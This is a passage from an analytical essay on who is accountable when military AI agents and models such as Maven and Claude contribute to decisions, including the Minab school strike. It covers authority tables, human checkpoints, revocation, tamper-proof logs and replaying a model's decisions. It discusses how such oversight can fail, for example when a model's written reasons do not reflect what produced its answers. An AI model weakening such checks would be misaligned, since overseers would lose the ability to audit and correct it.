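| Limits | Move maintenance units only, and only under the conditions in the allocation record |
| Lost contact | Start no new moves for a brigade that is out of contact |
| Who may revoke | The duty officer may suspend the agent at once; after a suspected fault, only the chief of staff may restore it |
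| What the system logs | Every proposal and order, the reports and plan behind it, the options it discarded, the agent's version, and who approved it and when |
| Who answers | The commander for delegating; the chief of staff for keeping the agent within its limits; the technicians for its permissions; the duty officer for errors that review should catch |

The last entry needs the most thought. Suppose the agent moves the maintenance unit that is keeping the only bridge open. If the list of protected units was out of date, the officer who maintains the list should answer for it. If the list was correct but the software let the order through, the technicians should. If the move waited on the duty officer's screen for ten minutes with a clear warning, the duty officer should. But if it was one of 60 proposals the duty officer had to review that hour, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever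 allowed that workload.

### Human influence before the final approval

Annett and Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, propose that people influence a decision at several points. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, they object that approving each strike comes too late, because software may already have positioned forces and prioritized targets. Requiring a person to approve each of those earlier steps would remove most of the speed gained from the software.

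Their answer is to build the commander's intent into the software as limits and weights. They describe an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(*f*), where *f* is how quickly each part of the behaviour changes. Lasting goals and policy limits are at the low end, and quick reactions to local events are at the high end. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part to produce the system's actual behaviour, S(*f*). For example, a commander near a tense border might keep the weight on policy limits high and reduce the weight on quick reactions.

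The mathematics is best treated as an analogy for now, because Annett and Giordano give no method for measuring the frequency of an agent's behaviour, and they use S(*f*) for the resulting behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the diagram. The scheme would also give the engineers who choose the weights part of the commander's authority over risk, much as correcting for human biases does in the Air Force's model. The commander should therefore see the translated version, try it on a few familiar cases and sign it.

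In the more practical second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano call for compulsory human checkpoints when a decision passes a set threshold of escalation, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that an auditor can examine. They also match the form of human involvement to the amount of autonomy. When software only prioritises options, its framing may influence people before they deliberate, so they have to question its assumptions. When it carries out limited tasks, people may slip into passive monitoring, so they need scheduled reviews and set points for intervention. When it selects and executes actions by itself within a defined mission, responsibility spreads across the people who designed and authorised it, so the organisation has to settle who is accountable before the system is used.

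The division could sensibly place a checkpoint before any move that an enemy might mistake for preparation to attack, such as sending bridging equipment forward. An officer would then decide while refusing was still easy, before the agent had committed fuel and trucks to the move.

### The supplier's place in the loop

A model's supplier influences decisions through the way it trains the model, the updates it releases and the terms of its contract. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over how much of this influence a supplier may keep.

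The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive action against a major American technology company. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

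Anthropic wanted what the authority table calls a veto over two uses of its models. The Pentagon held that the government decides how to use a lawful tool and that no supplier should have a veto. The June memorandum, which is White House policy for all national security agencies, goes further than contract terms. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

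Courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

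Both rulings concerned the designations, so they don't settle who would be responsible for a strike that a model had helped to plan. But the appeals court's reasoning supports giving the supplier its own entries in an authority table, because a company with enough influence over its model to be a security risk also has enough to affect decisions.

A ban on unapproved changes would remove only part of the supplier's influence. Under the memorandum, a government official has to approve each material modification, and Hegseth's 30-day target for new models could make this a frequent task. The official would hold formal authority, but the supplier would know far more about what had changed, so it would keep much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority unless the official had independent test results. A contract can stop the supplier from changing a model remotely, but a frozen model still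 keeps the tendencies the supplier influenced in training, such as which requests it refuses and how cautious its advice is.

### Maven and the strike on the Minab school

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to assign responsibility after the event. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. NOTUS describes the attack as a mistaken US strike on a girls' school that had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

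The explanations for the strike are less certain. Press reports citing unnamed US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't check these claims against the official record.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

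A database might have kept an old military label for the building, Maven might have displayed the label correctly, and an officer might have approved the strike because of it. The software would have worked as designed and a human would have made the final decision, but the outdated label would have determined the outcome. The Pentagon's general statement about "the human operator" would be fair if the officer had ignored a warning. But if the officer had no way of knowing the label was old, the statement would point to someone who could have done little to prevent the strike.

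The speed of the campaign doesn't settle the question either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If each target took 30 minutes to check, the work would take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts working at a time. The US armed forces could easily supply that many, and they may have checked many of the targets before the war. An inquiry would need to establish how long anyone spent checking this building and how old their information was.

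### The records an inquiry would need

Under the test given earlier, the people with effective authority are those who would have changed the outcome by acting differently. With the records below, an inquiry could apply that test to the Minab strike.

| Question | Record | Who might have held effective authority |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the building have a military label? | The entry's edit history, its last review and the dated images available | Those who maintained the database or set its review schedule |
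| How did it get onto the strike list? | Maven's sources, rankings and discarded options | Those who configured the ranking |
| Did Claude contribute? | The model's version, instructions, inputs and outputs | Those who chose the model and wrote its instructions, and the supplier |
| Who knew of the warnings? | Messages, with the times at which people received and opened them | Anyone who could have passed on a warning or acted on it |
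| What did the approving officer know? | A copy of the screen, the time spent on it and the number of other targets waiting | The officer, or whoever set the pace |
| Could anyone have stopped the strike later? | The times of the approval, the order and the last chance to recall the weapon | Anyone with a working veto |

An inquiry could also replay the decision. It might correct the label and run the same version of the software on the same data, repeating the test several times because a language model's answers vary. If the school dropped off the strike list in nearly every run, the label was probably decisive. The inquiry could also give the original data to analysts without the AI tools, hiding the school among other sites so that they didn't recognise it. If most of them chose it too, the AI would have made little difference to the selection, though it might still have reduced the time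 available for checking.

A replay is possible only if someone has kept the model, its instructions and the data as they were on the day of the incident. A supplier may withdraw a version within months, and a live database changes constantly. The order that delegates the function should therefore require that copies of all three be kept after any serious incident.

The Senate committee's requirement to record the logic behind target selection would be hard to meet with a learned model. The model can write out its reasons, but those may not be what produced the answer, so a log of its inputs and steps is better evidence.

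Whoever keeps these records also affects what an inquiry can find. Amodei's remark suggests that a supplier may not know how the military used its model in a given strike, so the only complete log may belong to the organisation under investigation. An office outside the unit's chain of command should hold a copy that the unit can't edit.
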